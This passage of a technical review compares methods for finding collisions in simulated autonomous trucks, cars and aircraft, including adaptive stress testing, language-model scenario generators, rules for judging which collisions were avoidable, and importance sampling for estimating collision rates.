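AST is supposed to find the most likely collision, but the collisions it found were far less likely than those DiFS found. Their mean log densities differ by about 1,380, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 10⁵⁹⁹ in density.

Suppose that both kinds of collision occurred after 700 steps, with two errors per step. If the DiFS errors were typical random noise, their root-mean-square size would be one standard deviation. The AST errors would need a root-mean-square size of about 1.7 standard deviations to produce the gap. A single error of that size is not unusual, but random noise would practically never average that much over 1,400 errors.

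The reward partly explains why AST found such unlikely collisions. A run without a collision lost 5,000 points plus 1,000 for each unit of distance by which the truck missed the nearest vehicle, so keeping the errors small had little effect on the reward until the network could cause collisions reliably. The mean log density improved from −4,506 in training to −2,870 in evaluation, which suggests that longer training might have helped, but Warner and colleagues say the simulator limited how long they could train.

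In the tuning runs, a high find rate did not mean that the collisions found were likely ones. The two highest mean log densities, −1,186 and −1,885, came from learning rates at which the network caused collisions in only 3 percent of runs. These results are similar to those of DiFS, though each is based on only about nine collisions. Among the settings that caused collisions in at least 90 percent of runs, the highest mean log density was −3,182.

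Warner and colleagues conclude that AST needs few runs to find collisions but tends to find one kind, while DiFS finds likelier and more varied ones. Their results support the claim that DiFS finds likelier collisions. In the same scenario, DiFS found failures with much higher probability density, so AST had not found the most likely one. AST's collisions therefore show ways the planner can fail, but not the most probable way.

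Warner and colleagues report only totals, not the number of steps or the average per step, so some of the gap between AST and DiFS may come from unequal run lengths. For run length to explain the whole gap, AST's collisions would have to come after nearly twice as many steps as those from DiFS. That seems unlikely, because the cut-in largely determines when a collision can occur.

The problem is worse for the claim that DiFS collisions are about as likely as ordinary random runs, which always last for the full simulation. Even if a collision has the same probability density as an ordinary run, collisions as a group can be very rare. Ten heads in a row is as likely as any other particular sequence of ten coin tosses, but nearly all sequences contain some tails. Similarly, harmless sequences of position errors may far outnumber the ones that make the truck crash.

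### Finding patterns in the errors

An engineer cannot tell what to fix from a list of 284 collisions, each with hundreds of position errors. Warner and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, a statistical method that describes many sequences as an average plus a few patterns of variation.

Suppose three collisions had sideways errors of (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 3, 6) over three steps. Their average is (0, 2, 4), and each collision's errors equal that average plus −1, 0 or +1 times the pattern (0, 1, 2). The average, the pattern and one number per collision therefore describe all nine errors. The pattern's largest entry is at the third step, where the errors differ most between collisions.

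Warner and colleagues applied the method to 300 collisions caused by the trained AST network and sorted the resulting patterns into three groups. They converted the groups back into sequences of errors, which they call "eigenfailures", and replayed them. These simplified sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested, including ones slightly different from the original.

The patterns from the analysis had their largest entries just before impact, which suggests that position errors matter most at that stage of a cut-in. The collisions required errors that shifted the car's perceived position to the left. AST also shifted it to the right earlier in the run, which lowered the run's likelihood without helping to cause the crash. Warner and colleagues regard this as a weakness of AST and similar reinforcement learning methods, and it probably explains part of the gap between AST and DiFS.

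Their conclusion that lengthwise errors affect the outcome more than sideways ones is less convincing. They infer it from the fact that lengthwise errors varied more among the collisions. But principal component analysis measures how collisions differ, and an error necessary for every collision may hardly vary. In the small example, adding a sideways error of 5 metres at the first step of every collision would change the average error but not how the errors vary between collisions. The consistent sideways errors may therefore be the essential ones, which would also fit the finding that the collisions required a leftward shift. Replaying the collisions with only one kind of error at a time would show which kind matters more.

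Warner and colleagues also hope to trace the patterns back to flaws in a vehicle's perception. This experiment could not do that, because the search supplied the errors itself. The search found errors that the planner cannot tolerate, but engineers would have to examine recordings from real sensors to learn whether their perception software makes similar ones.

### How far the truck results reach

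All the truck results come from one family of cut-ins. When Warner and colleagues moved the target cut-in distance 5 metres in either direction, the trained AST network caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance, so its method does not depend on one exact gap. The tests did not cover junctions, roadworks or a stationary vehicle in the lane. Warner and colleagues list a wider variety of scenarios as future work and say they did not examine differences between the simulation and reality.

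Torc employed three of the nine authors and helped fund the study. Its participation gave the researchers access to software that outsiders cannot normally test, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment. The paper attributes the lack of collisions in random runs to the planner's high reliability, which is reasonable for the cut-in and noise tested but too broad a claim about the planner in general. The paper does not report that Torc changed the planner as a result, so it demonstrates a way to find failures but not yet an improvement in safety.

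### Generators that use language models or near misses

Several other groups have built programs to produce many collisions, or many kinds of collision, without a disturbance model. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models. The smaller one, the Student, writes scenarios in batches of ten. Each scenario gives two cars a target speed and a position around the car under test, such as front-left or directly ahead, with new instructions every ten seconds. When the collision rate or the time needed to cause a collision stops improving, the larger model, the Teacher, suggests a new strategy.

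One study tested the built-in autopilot of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, at two speeds on one map. Averaged over both speeds, 90.8 percent of scenarios from the study's own method ended in a collision. The rate was 79.1 percent for PAFOT, which evolves scenarios by repeatedly altering and combining the best ones, and 64.0 percent for ChatScene, in which a language model writes scenarios without learning from the results.

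The data do not show that the Teacher made collisions more frequent. At the higher speed, scenarios written with its advice ended in a collision 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.6 percent for scenarios written without it. The advised scenarios accounted for 77 percent of the collisions, but also for 78 percent of all scenarios. The comparison isn't a fair test of the Teacher, because the Teacher intervened only when the search was already stuck. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated its effect, and they did not compare the pair with a single stronger model.

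Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present Foresee, which starts from simulated drives that ended safely. Foresee works in stages:

1. It identifies moments when another road user came close to the path of the car under test, or could have done so after a small change.
2. It ranks those moments by risk and cuts out a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the highest-ranked ones.
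3. It makes four altered copies of each clip, for example by replacing a nearby car with a faster model or changing its steering.
4. It simulates the copies and records any collisions.

Foresee was tested on two neural-network driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, in the CARLA simulator. Using 10-second clips around up to four moments per drive, it found an average of 122 collisions, compared with 53 when the moments were chosen at random and 88 when they were chosen by SelfOracle, a program that looks for unusual camera images. On InterFuser alone, Foresee found 94 collisions, while an exhaustive search around every second of every drive found 233. But the exhaustive searches took about 43 days of computing, much longer than Foresee.

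Chen and colleagues, who search for conflicts before collisions, measured how much each part of their method contributes. On the straight road, the full method found an average of 310 collisions of 11 types in 1,600 steps. Without the conflict stage, it found 197 collisions of 7 types. When they also replaced their targeted changes to the other cars' speeds with random ones, it found 123 collisions of 4 types. They also compared the full method on a full city map with Legend, which uses a language model to turn accident reports into scenarios. Their method found 13 types of collision and Legend found 11, though Legend reached its first collision sooner.

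*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose traffic situations with fog, rain or darkness. The simulator, HighwayEnv, has no cameras, so the paper represents bad weather as errors in the positions and speeds supplied to a simple rule-based driver. Other programs compare each run with a clear-weather version and decide which scenarios to explore further. Sharing results between these programs raised the number of failures per 100 scenarios from 14 to 52 on a highway, but lowered it from 58 to 52 at a roundabout. With only 50 rounds of testing per arrangement, the small drop at the roundabout could be due to chance.

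### Whether collision counts can be compared

The find rates in these studies range from 3 to 95 percent, but the experiments differ in almost everything that affects the rate.

| Study | System tested | What the search could change | What counted | Find rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues, AST | Commercial truck planner | Errors in a car's perceived position | Collision | 94.6% |
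| Warner and colleagues, DiFS | The same planner | The same errors | Collision | 3.1% |
| Ghazal and colleagues | CARLA autopilot | Speeds and positions of two cars | Collision with either car | 90.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Baidu Apollo 7.0 | Speeds and lane changes of two cars | Collision caused by Apollo | 19% |
| Naziri and Stocco | InterFuser | Model and steering of nearby road users | Collision with a road user or object | 8% |
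| Gu and colleagues | Simple rule-based driver | Traffic and perception errors | Several kinds of failure | 52% on the highway |

The search against CARLA's autopilot could direct two cars to box it in, and its results included some collisions that the autopilot did not cause, so the table does not show that the autopilot is almost five times as likely to crash as Apollo. The truck planner's 94.6 percent also does not show that it is worse than the rule-based driver.

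"Failure" also has different meanings. Gu and colleagues count near misses, lane departures, speed violations and perception faults as well as collisions. Their introduction describes the increase from 14 to 52 failures as an increase in scenarios that cause collisions, but their results give a collision rate of only 13 percent for the arrangement with 52 failures. In their results, Ghazal and colleagues use "time to collision" to mean the time from the start of a run to the crash, not the traffic engineer's measure of how soon two vehicles would meet.

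One experiment can produce several rates. Naziri and Stocco report a failure rate of 34 percent for InterFuser, calculated as collisions divided by clips. Since they simulated four altered copies of each clip, only about 8 percent of the simulations ended in a collision. Rates per hour also depend on how long the runs last. At the higher speed, Ghazal and colleagues report 162 collisions per simulated hour for PAFOT and 128 for their own program. If each run without a crash is counted as 60 seconds, their collision rates and average times to a crash imply about 91 for PAFOT and 155 for their program, which would reverse the order. They do not explain the discrepancy.

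The same tool can also give very different results in different evaluations. In tests by Chen and colleagues, AV-Fuzzer found about 302 collisions in 1,600 steps, or about one every five steps. Naziri and Stocco cite an earlier evaluation in which it found one failure every 20 simulations.

Counting distinct failures reduces the weight of repeated crashes, but only if researchers agree on what makes two failures distinct. Chen and colleagues sorted collisions visually by how the vehicles moved and found 11 types on average. Ghazal and colleagues report about 404 distinct failures per repetition because they treat two failures as distinct whenever either car's planned positions or speed band differs. Two of their distinct failures could therefore end in nearly identical crashes.

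Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because researchers can run each search on the same driving system with the same failure event and number of simulations. They can then see which search finds more failures under those conditions. To compare two driving systems, a tester would instead have to use the same search and limits for both, and replay each system's failures on the other.

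## Separating avoidable from unavoidable collisions

A search rewarded for contact can find failures that expose no fault in the driving software. Corso and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side, and counted a failure when the leading car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the car behind it. In all 25 failures from their ordinary search, the leading car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved up against it. Better braking could not have prevented these failures, because the car was already stationary.

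An engineer looking for faults to repair wants to find avoidable collisions, which are those that a stated reference would have prevented in the same situation. The reference can be the vehicle's physical limits, a rule about responsibility or a model of a human driver. Testers can also rank all collisions by likelihood, without a reference. These approaches often give different results for a sudden cut-in. In the examples below, as in the earlier one, a truck travels at 25 m/s and a car moves into its lane at 17 m/s, but the gap between them varies.

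### Physical limits

Warner and colleagues classed four of their nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable because preventing them would have required braking harder than the truck's limit of 7 m/s². They attributed the other five to the planner.

Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on when the tester applies the limit, which Warner and colleagues do not state. The required deceleration rises as the gap closes. If a truck approaches a car straight ahead at a steady 10 m/s, the required deceleration passes 7 m/s² when the gap falls to 7.1 metres, 0.7 seconds before impact. By then the collision would count as unavoidable, even if the truck had ten seconds in which to brake and the planner ignored the car throughout. In the truck study, the required deceleration passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. The car may have entered the truck's path just then, which would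 excuse the planner, but the planner may instead have let the gap shrink.

Some of the five collisions attributed to the planner may have been sideways contacts, which the formula does not suit. In a straight approach at the speeds typical of these crashes, the required deceleration should exceed the limit before every impact.

A fairer test starts from the moment the danger became visible. In the cut-in, the truck closes on the car at 8 m/s and needs 4.6 metres to lose that speed when braking at 7 m/s². If its software takes half a second to react, it needs 8.6 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 6 metres is therefore avoidable, because the truck could have braked in time if its software had reacted faster. Testers who include the software's own delay in the limit will wrongly class this collision as unavoidable.

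Ghazal and colleagues use a broader rule that also considers steering. They call a collision avoidable if, at any instant in the last two seconds, the vehicle had at least 5 metres of space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

*v*² / (2 · 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where *v* is its speed in metres per second. By this rule, 39.8 percent of the collisions with CARLA's autopilot were avoidable in one speed setting and 80.3 percent in the other. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

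Their rule gives the wrong result for the stopped car. At zero speed, the required distance is 1.5 metres. A pedestrian walking towards the front of the car at 1.4 m/s is still 2.8 metres away two seconds before contact, so the rule classifies the collision as avoidable. Their experiments involved only vehicles, but the rule would make the same error for a stationary car struck from behind on an open road. To avoid this error, a tester has to check both whether there was room to brake or steer and whether doing so would have prevented the contact.

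### Responsibility rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. If every road user followed the rules, no collisions would occur. If a collision does occur, RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous.

For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the situation is dangerous lengthwise when the gap is smaller than

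*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear vehicle accelerates at *a* until its driver responds and then brakes at only *b*<sub>min</sub>, while the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at *b*<sub>max</sub>. If the result is negative, any gap is safe.

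Suppose both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 1 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> is 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> is 7 m/s². The rear vehicle covers 12.6 metres before braking and 81.3 metres while braking. The front vehicle stops in 44.6 metres, so the safe gap is about 49 metres. A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance.

A situation is dangerous when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear vehicle must brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder after the response time. If it was the sideways distance, both vehicles must stop moving sideways.

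Corso and colleagues built these rules into the reward for a neural-network search with one car and one pedestrian. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run. For other runs, they replaced the miss distance in the penalty with a term based on that share. They drew 1,000 runs from the network trained with each reward. The car was blameless in the most common type of collision found with the ordinary reward. With the new reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them.

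In one of these collisions, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it because errors had been added to its sensor readings. The car is responsible under the rules, but an engineer would still have to decide whether to improve the sensors or make the driving software more cautious about their readings. The choice of parameters also affects who is held responsible. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero and the required braking to 0.7 *g*, close to the limit of a good road surface, so any delay by the car counted as improper. They warn developers to choose these values carefully.

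Corso and colleagues tested their bonus for dissimilar failures separately, in the simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. Of the 25 failures found with the bonus, the leading car caused four by braking too little for a pedestrian, the second car caused six by following too closely, and pedestrians caused the remaining 15. The bonus did not exclude failures that the cars did not cause, and they left combining it with the responsibility rules to future work.

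The responsibility rules give the right result for the stopped car, which can do no better than stand still. In the cut-in, they are too lenient on the truck. With the parameters above, the safe gap behind a car travelling at 17 m/s is 73 metres, so the lengthwise distance is already too short while the car is in the next lane. Because the sideways distance becomes too short last, the subset of rules that Corso and colleagues use only requires the truck to avoid drifting sideways, and it would bear no responsibility even if it never braked.

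### The UN's model driver

Regulators have preferred to judge collisions by what a good human driver would have done. In 2021 the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and fully take over the driving for part of a trip. As *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains, such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation provides two driver models for deciding which collisions are preventable when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, and when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It provides no model for collisions in which a pedestrian walks into a stopped car.

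Both models can brake but not steer. One represents a "competent and careful" driver with fixed reaction times. In a cut-in, the driver notices the other car once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, but brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Deceleration then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 7.6 m/s². The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency.

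Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car cutting in, which is 1.8 metres wide, moves sideways at 1 m/s. The driver with fixed reaction times begins to brake about 0.7 seconds after the car touches the lane marking, and avoids a collision only if the gap at that moment was at least 11.9 metres. The table compares this with the results for the other two references.

| Gap when the car touches the lane marking | Braking limit of 7 m/s² | Responsibility rules as Corso and colleagues apply them | Model driver with fixed reaction times |
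|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m | Avoidable | Truck not responsible | Preventable |
| 10 m | Avoidable | Truck not responsible | Not preventable |
| 4 m | Unavoidable | Truck not responsible | Not preventable |

If the car moves sideways at 2 m/s instead, the model driver needs a gap of 13.8 metres. A person would probably react sooner to such an abrupt movement, but the model's delay stays the same.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes recorded in the United States. In each, another vehicle had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. They removed the human's braking from the recording and let each model brake instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

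The model with fixed reaction times crashed in three of the 38 events, all of which involved a fast sideways movement. It braked in 34 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human. The median delay across the 34 was 0.5 seconds. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 events, by more than 2 seconds in five of them, and it once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

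Near-crashes are a biased sample, because the human avoided the collision in every one. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so excluding them probably had little effect. Two-thirds of the drivers were also under 35. A model of a careful driver should do at least as well as they did. A system that matches the late-braking model could therefore pass even if it crashes where ordinary people would not. Using the early-braking model could lead to the opposite error, where a crash is judged preventable even though no attentive person would have foreseen it.

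The UN has since extended the human standard to automated driving in general. Its 2026 regulation requires automated vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests, according to a March 2026 session report available from GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers may therefore have more freedom to choose the model driver.

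### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has developed its own model driver, NIEON (a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict). For each type of conflict, Waymo defines when another road user's behaviour first becomes surprising and when the need to act is clear. The longer the evidence takes to build up between those moments, the later the model responds. Waymo fitted this relationship to recorded human driving, but staff still mark the two moments by hand.

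After responding, the model brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², which it reaches in less than 0.3 seconds. The tester simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best outcome. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out that a human has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing which will work, and that no real driver is attentive all the time. Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as this model across groups of similar scenarios, though not in every scenario.

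In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the software with the model in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. They began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the 91 with sufficient records, without knowing who would use the results or why. Excluding heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour and unsuitable maps left 72 crashes. The researchers then replaced one of the original drivers in each crash with the Waymo software and simulated the approach to the collision again.

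The comparison with NIEON covers the 16 simulations in which the software had to brake or swerve urgently because another road user acted unexpectedly. It excludes cases in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

| | Waymo software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk, compared with the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

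The software prevented two more of the 16 collisions than the model did, which is too small a difference to show that the software is generally better. Scanlon and colleagues add that the software reduced injury risk more than the model did in every event. That can apply only to the six collisions the model did not prevent, because preventing the other ten left no risk to reduce further.

Waymo employed all the authors and developed the software, the model driver and the simulator. Some of its choices put the software at a disadvantage, such as simulating unusually long computing delays. Even so, an independent group would have to repeat the comparison, preferably with its own model driver, before the result could be strong evidence in a dispute over a crash.

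### Ranking by likelihood

Testers can also keep every collision and rank them by likelihood. They then don't need to assign blame, but ranking alone does not solve the problem of pedestrians walking into a stopped car. Adaptive stress testing already favours likely collisions, yet it returned 25 pedestrians who moved up against a stationary car. In that simulation, pedestrians were as likely to walk towards a car as in any other direction. Real pedestrians usually stop or walk around it, and a disturbance model that included this would rank these collisions lower. An ordinary cut-in would stay near the top whoever was responsible, but one with a gap of 2 metres would rank lower if drivers rarely cut in that closely.

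Other crash generators also produce road users who don't try to avoid a collision. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared crashes from two of these generators with reconstructed real crashes. Vehicles in the real crashes braked harder as the impact approached, while the other vehicles in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating towards the vehicle under test.

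Peng and colleagues therefore built CrashSim, which finds a real crash similar to the traffic scene and uses it to guide how the simulated road users move. It also uses US crash statistics to choose among types of crash. Its crashes resembled real ones more closely than the other two generators' crashes did, which is partly to be expected because real crashes guide the simulation. CrashSim can keep the types of crash in realistic proportions, but a tester cannot learn from those proportions how often any type would happen to a particular vehicle.

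Likelihood and avoidability can also be used together, as in UN Regulation 157, which refers to collisions that are both foreseeable and preventable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates the probability that a skilled, attentive driver could not avoid a collision, rather than classifying the collision as preventable or not. A tester could then prioritize common situations in which such a driver would almost always avoid a collision.

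### Caution before the conflict

A filter based on fault can hide collisions that a better system would prevent by slowing down earlier. Suppose a car passes a row of parked vans at 11 m/s and a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 8 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at about 10 m/s. At 7 m/s, it would have stopped in just over 10 metres. If the tester starts the model driver at 11 m/s, the model crashes too, and the filter discards the collision.

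In Waymo's comparison, the NIEON model starts with the speed and position that the Waymo software had when the conflict began, so the comparison can reveal a slow reaction but not a careless approach. The responsibility rules in Corso and colleagues' search have a similar weakness, because a response counts as improper under them only once a collision is imminent.

Simulations of the Chandler crashes suggest that caution before a conflict can prevent many collisions. In the 39 simulations where the Waymo software had to respond to another road user's mistake, it avoided 32 collisions (82 percent). It needed an urgent manoeuvre in only 12 of those 32 and avoided the other 20 through ordinary driving before the conflict. Some of the original drivers may have been speeding or drunk, which would make their crashes easier to avoid this way.

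The usual reply is that a duty of caution needs a limit, because almost any collision would be avoidable if the car crawled everywhere. Engineers with hundreds of failures to examine also have to begin with those they can fix. These are good reasons to sort collisions, but not to delete the ones labelled unavoidable. As *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes, UN Regulation 157 recognises that automated systems can prevent some collisions that a competent human could not.

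Testers could rerun the unavoidable collisions with the vehicle approaching more slowly or leaving a larger gap. They would also have to vary the timing, because a slower car may miss a pedestrian only by arriving after the pedestrian has crossed. If the change prevents the collision at most timings, the planner should have chosen the lower speed or larger gap.

### Aircraft with no useful advisory left

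Aircraft can also reach states from which no advisory will prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Suppose two aircraft approach head-on in level flight at the same height, and only one has a collision avoidance system. Its pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft are 100 feet apart vertically about 10.5 seconds after it is issued. Katz and colleagues also describe a stronger advisory of 2,500 feet per minute, but it achieves this separation only half a second sooner, because the aircraft is still accelerating when it has climbed 100 feet.

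If the aircraft will be within 500 feet horizontally in less than 10 seconds, neither advisory can prevent the NMAC. At a closing speed of 480 knots, the aircraft are still about 1.4 nautical miles apart 10 seconds before they reach that distance. If both have the system and manoeuvre in opposite directions, each needs to move only 50 feet, and the limit falls from 10 seconds to about 8.5.

A program can find such states by working backwards. It marks every NMAC state, then repeatedly marks every state from which all possible advisories lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. The options must include issuing no advisory. In one NMAC described earlier, ACAS X told two fast-moving aircraft to level off when they no longer had room to do so. That NMAC was avoidable, because TCAS issued no advisory in the same encounter and the aircraft passed safely.

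The number of states from which a collision is unavoidable depends on what the program assumes about the intruder aircraft. There are relatively few if it assumes the intruder will keep flying straight, and many more if it assumes the intruder may turn or dive towards the first aircraft at any moment.

Once a tester knows which states make a collision unavoidable, they can look for the last point in an encounter at which some advisory, or no advisory, would still have avoided it. If the system chose badly at that point, its logic is at fault. If it had not yet alerted, its alert threshold may be set too late. When a pilot suddenly dives towards an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely, a collision may become unavoidable before any reasonable alert threshold is reached. The fault then lies with the manoeuvre, or with whatever brought the aircraft so close together.

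## Estimating how often collisions would happen

After sorting the collisions a search found, a tester still doesn't know how often any of them would happen, because the search chose disturbances to cause failures. Regulators and operators need a rate, such as collisions per mile or per flight hour. To estimate one, the tester has to sample simulation runs with known probabilities and count the failures.

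### Counting failures in random runs

Direct Monte Carlo draws *n* runs from the disturbance model and divides the number of failures by *n*. If each run fails with a small probability *p*, the tester will see *np* failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*). The relative error of the estimate is therefore about

√(*np*) / *np* = 1/√(*np*)

The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures are observed. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10 percent, whether they took a thousand runs or a billion. If the probability of failure is one in a billion per run, collecting a hundred failures takes about 100 billion runs. Katz and colleagues say that a reliable estimate at that probability requires billions of encounters, but one billion would produce only one failure on average, and none 37 percent of the time.

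Runs without any failure still give an upper limit on *p*, the probability of failure per run. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

| Probability of failure per run | Runs needed for a 10 percent error | Failure-free runs needed to show that the probability is lower |
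|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

The truck planner's 2,000 collision-free runs, which took 26 hours, give a limit of 0.15 percent. At the same speed, lowering the limit to one in a million would take about four and a half years.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects the failure count. In the earlier example, a car hits a barrier 3 metres away if three standard normal errors add up to at least 3, which happens in 4.2 percent of random runs. Suppose the tester instead draws each error from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The errors now add up to 3 on average, so half the runs end in a collision.

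The tester then gives each collision a weight, which is its density under the disturbance model, *p*(*x*), divided by its density under the distribution used for the test, *q*(*x*). Statisticians call *q* the proposal. Here the weight is

*w* = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) = exp(−Σ*x*ᵢ²/2) / exp(−Σ(*x*ᵢ − 1)²/2) = exp(1.5 − Σ*x*ᵢ)

The estimate is the total weight of the collisions divided by the number of runs, including the safe ones. With four runs, the calculation might look like this:

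| Errors | Sum | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.7, 1.5) | 3.4 | Collision | exp(−1.9) = 0.150 |
| (0.3, 1.1, 0.9) | 2.3 | Safe | 0 |
| (2.0, 1.4, 1.1) | 4.5 | Collision | exp(−3.0) = 0.050 |
| (0.8, −0.4, 1.3) | 1.7 | Safe | 0 |

The contributions average 5 percent, and with more runs the average approaches the true 4.2 percent. The correction works because the proposal produces each path *q*/*p* times as often as the disturbance model does, and the weight cancels that factor.

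Reaching an error of 10 percent now takes about 210 runs, compared with 2,300 for direct Monte Carlo. The difference grows as failures become rarer. If the barrier is 9 metres away, the car hits it about once in ten million random runs. Shifting each mean to 3 then gives the same error in about 600 runs, while direct Monte Carlo would need nearly a billion.

### Finding a good proposal

In the barrier example it is obvious which way to shift the errors, but in a traffic simulator it usually isn't. Katz and colleagues recommend the cross-entropy method, which adapts the proposal in rounds. A simple version works like this:

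1. The program draws a batch of runs, at first from the disturbance model itself.
2. It keeps the tenth of the runs that came closest to failure.
3. It moves the mean of each disturbance to its average in those runs, weighted by *p*/*q*.
4. It repeats these steps until at least a tenth of the runs fail, then sets the means from the failures alone.
5. It draws a fresh set of runs from the final proposal and uses them for the estimate.

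With the barrier at 9 metres and large batches, the mean of each error moves from 0 to 1.0, then 1.9, 2.8 and 3.1. The first batch will almost certainly contain no collisions, but the program uses its nearest misses to determine which way to shift the means.

Collision rates are harder to estimate for long runs, because a few runs with large weights can dominate the estimate. If a run has 600 disturbances and the proposal shifts each by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the largest weight in the middle two-thirds is more than 100 times the smallest. Lee and colleagues also note that, unlike adaptive stress testing, these methods do not use the step-by-step structure of an encounter.

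A poor proposal can miss a whole type of failure without the tester noticing. Suppose, as before, that there is also a ditch on the car's other side, and that the car falls in if the errors add up to −3.1 or less. The true probability of failure is then 7.8 percent. With each mean shifted to 1, towards the barrier, only about one run in 4,700 ends in the ditch. A tester who makes 1,000 runs has an 81 percent chance of seeing no such run, and would typically report a probability of 4.2 percent with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The reported error is small because the tester calculates it from the same runs, none of which reached the ditch.

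If one of the 1,000 runs ends in the ditch, its weight is at least 99, so it adds about 10 percentage points to the estimate. Importance sampling is unbiased, which means that the average estimate over very many repetitions would be correct. But most testers make only one estimate, and in this example it would nearly always be far too low or far too high.

One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the original disturbance model. If a tenth of the runs come from it, *q* is never less than a tenth of *p*, so no weight can exceed 10. Another is to build the proposal from several known failures, such as those a search has found. Neither safeguard helps with a failure that is too rare to appear in the runs from the original model and that no search has found.

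### Risk ratios for aircraft

Aviation engineers avoid much of the computation by simulating only encounters, which begin with two aircraft already close to each other. They estimate the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) per encounter. To convert this probability into a rate per flight hour, they would have to multiply it by the number of encounters per flight hour.

To compare systems, they can skip this step and use the risk ratio, which is the NMAC probability with a system divided by the probability without it. The number of encounters per hour cancels out in the division. A ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes 90 percent of the risk.

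Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) if one aircraft has it, and about 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) if both have it and both crews respond to their advisories. The condition that both crews respond is important because pilots responded only 56 percent of the time in a large set of recorded advisories, according to an analysis cited in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020).

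Suppose both aircraft have TCAS and each crew responds with that probability, independently of the other. Both respond in 31 percent of encounters, one responds in 49 percent, and neither does in 19 percent. If one responding crew gives the same protection as one equipped aircraft, the risk ratio is

0.31/62 + 0.49/8 + 0.19 = 0.26

TCAS would then reduce the risk by a factor of about 4 instead of 62. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Being on a parallel approach was one of the two strongest influences on the pilots' response, and a crew on such an approach may ignore an advisory because it can see the other aircraft. Still, encounters in which neither crew responds account for most of the remaining risk in this calculation, and no improvement in the logic can help with those.

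### Comparing TCAS with ACAS Xa

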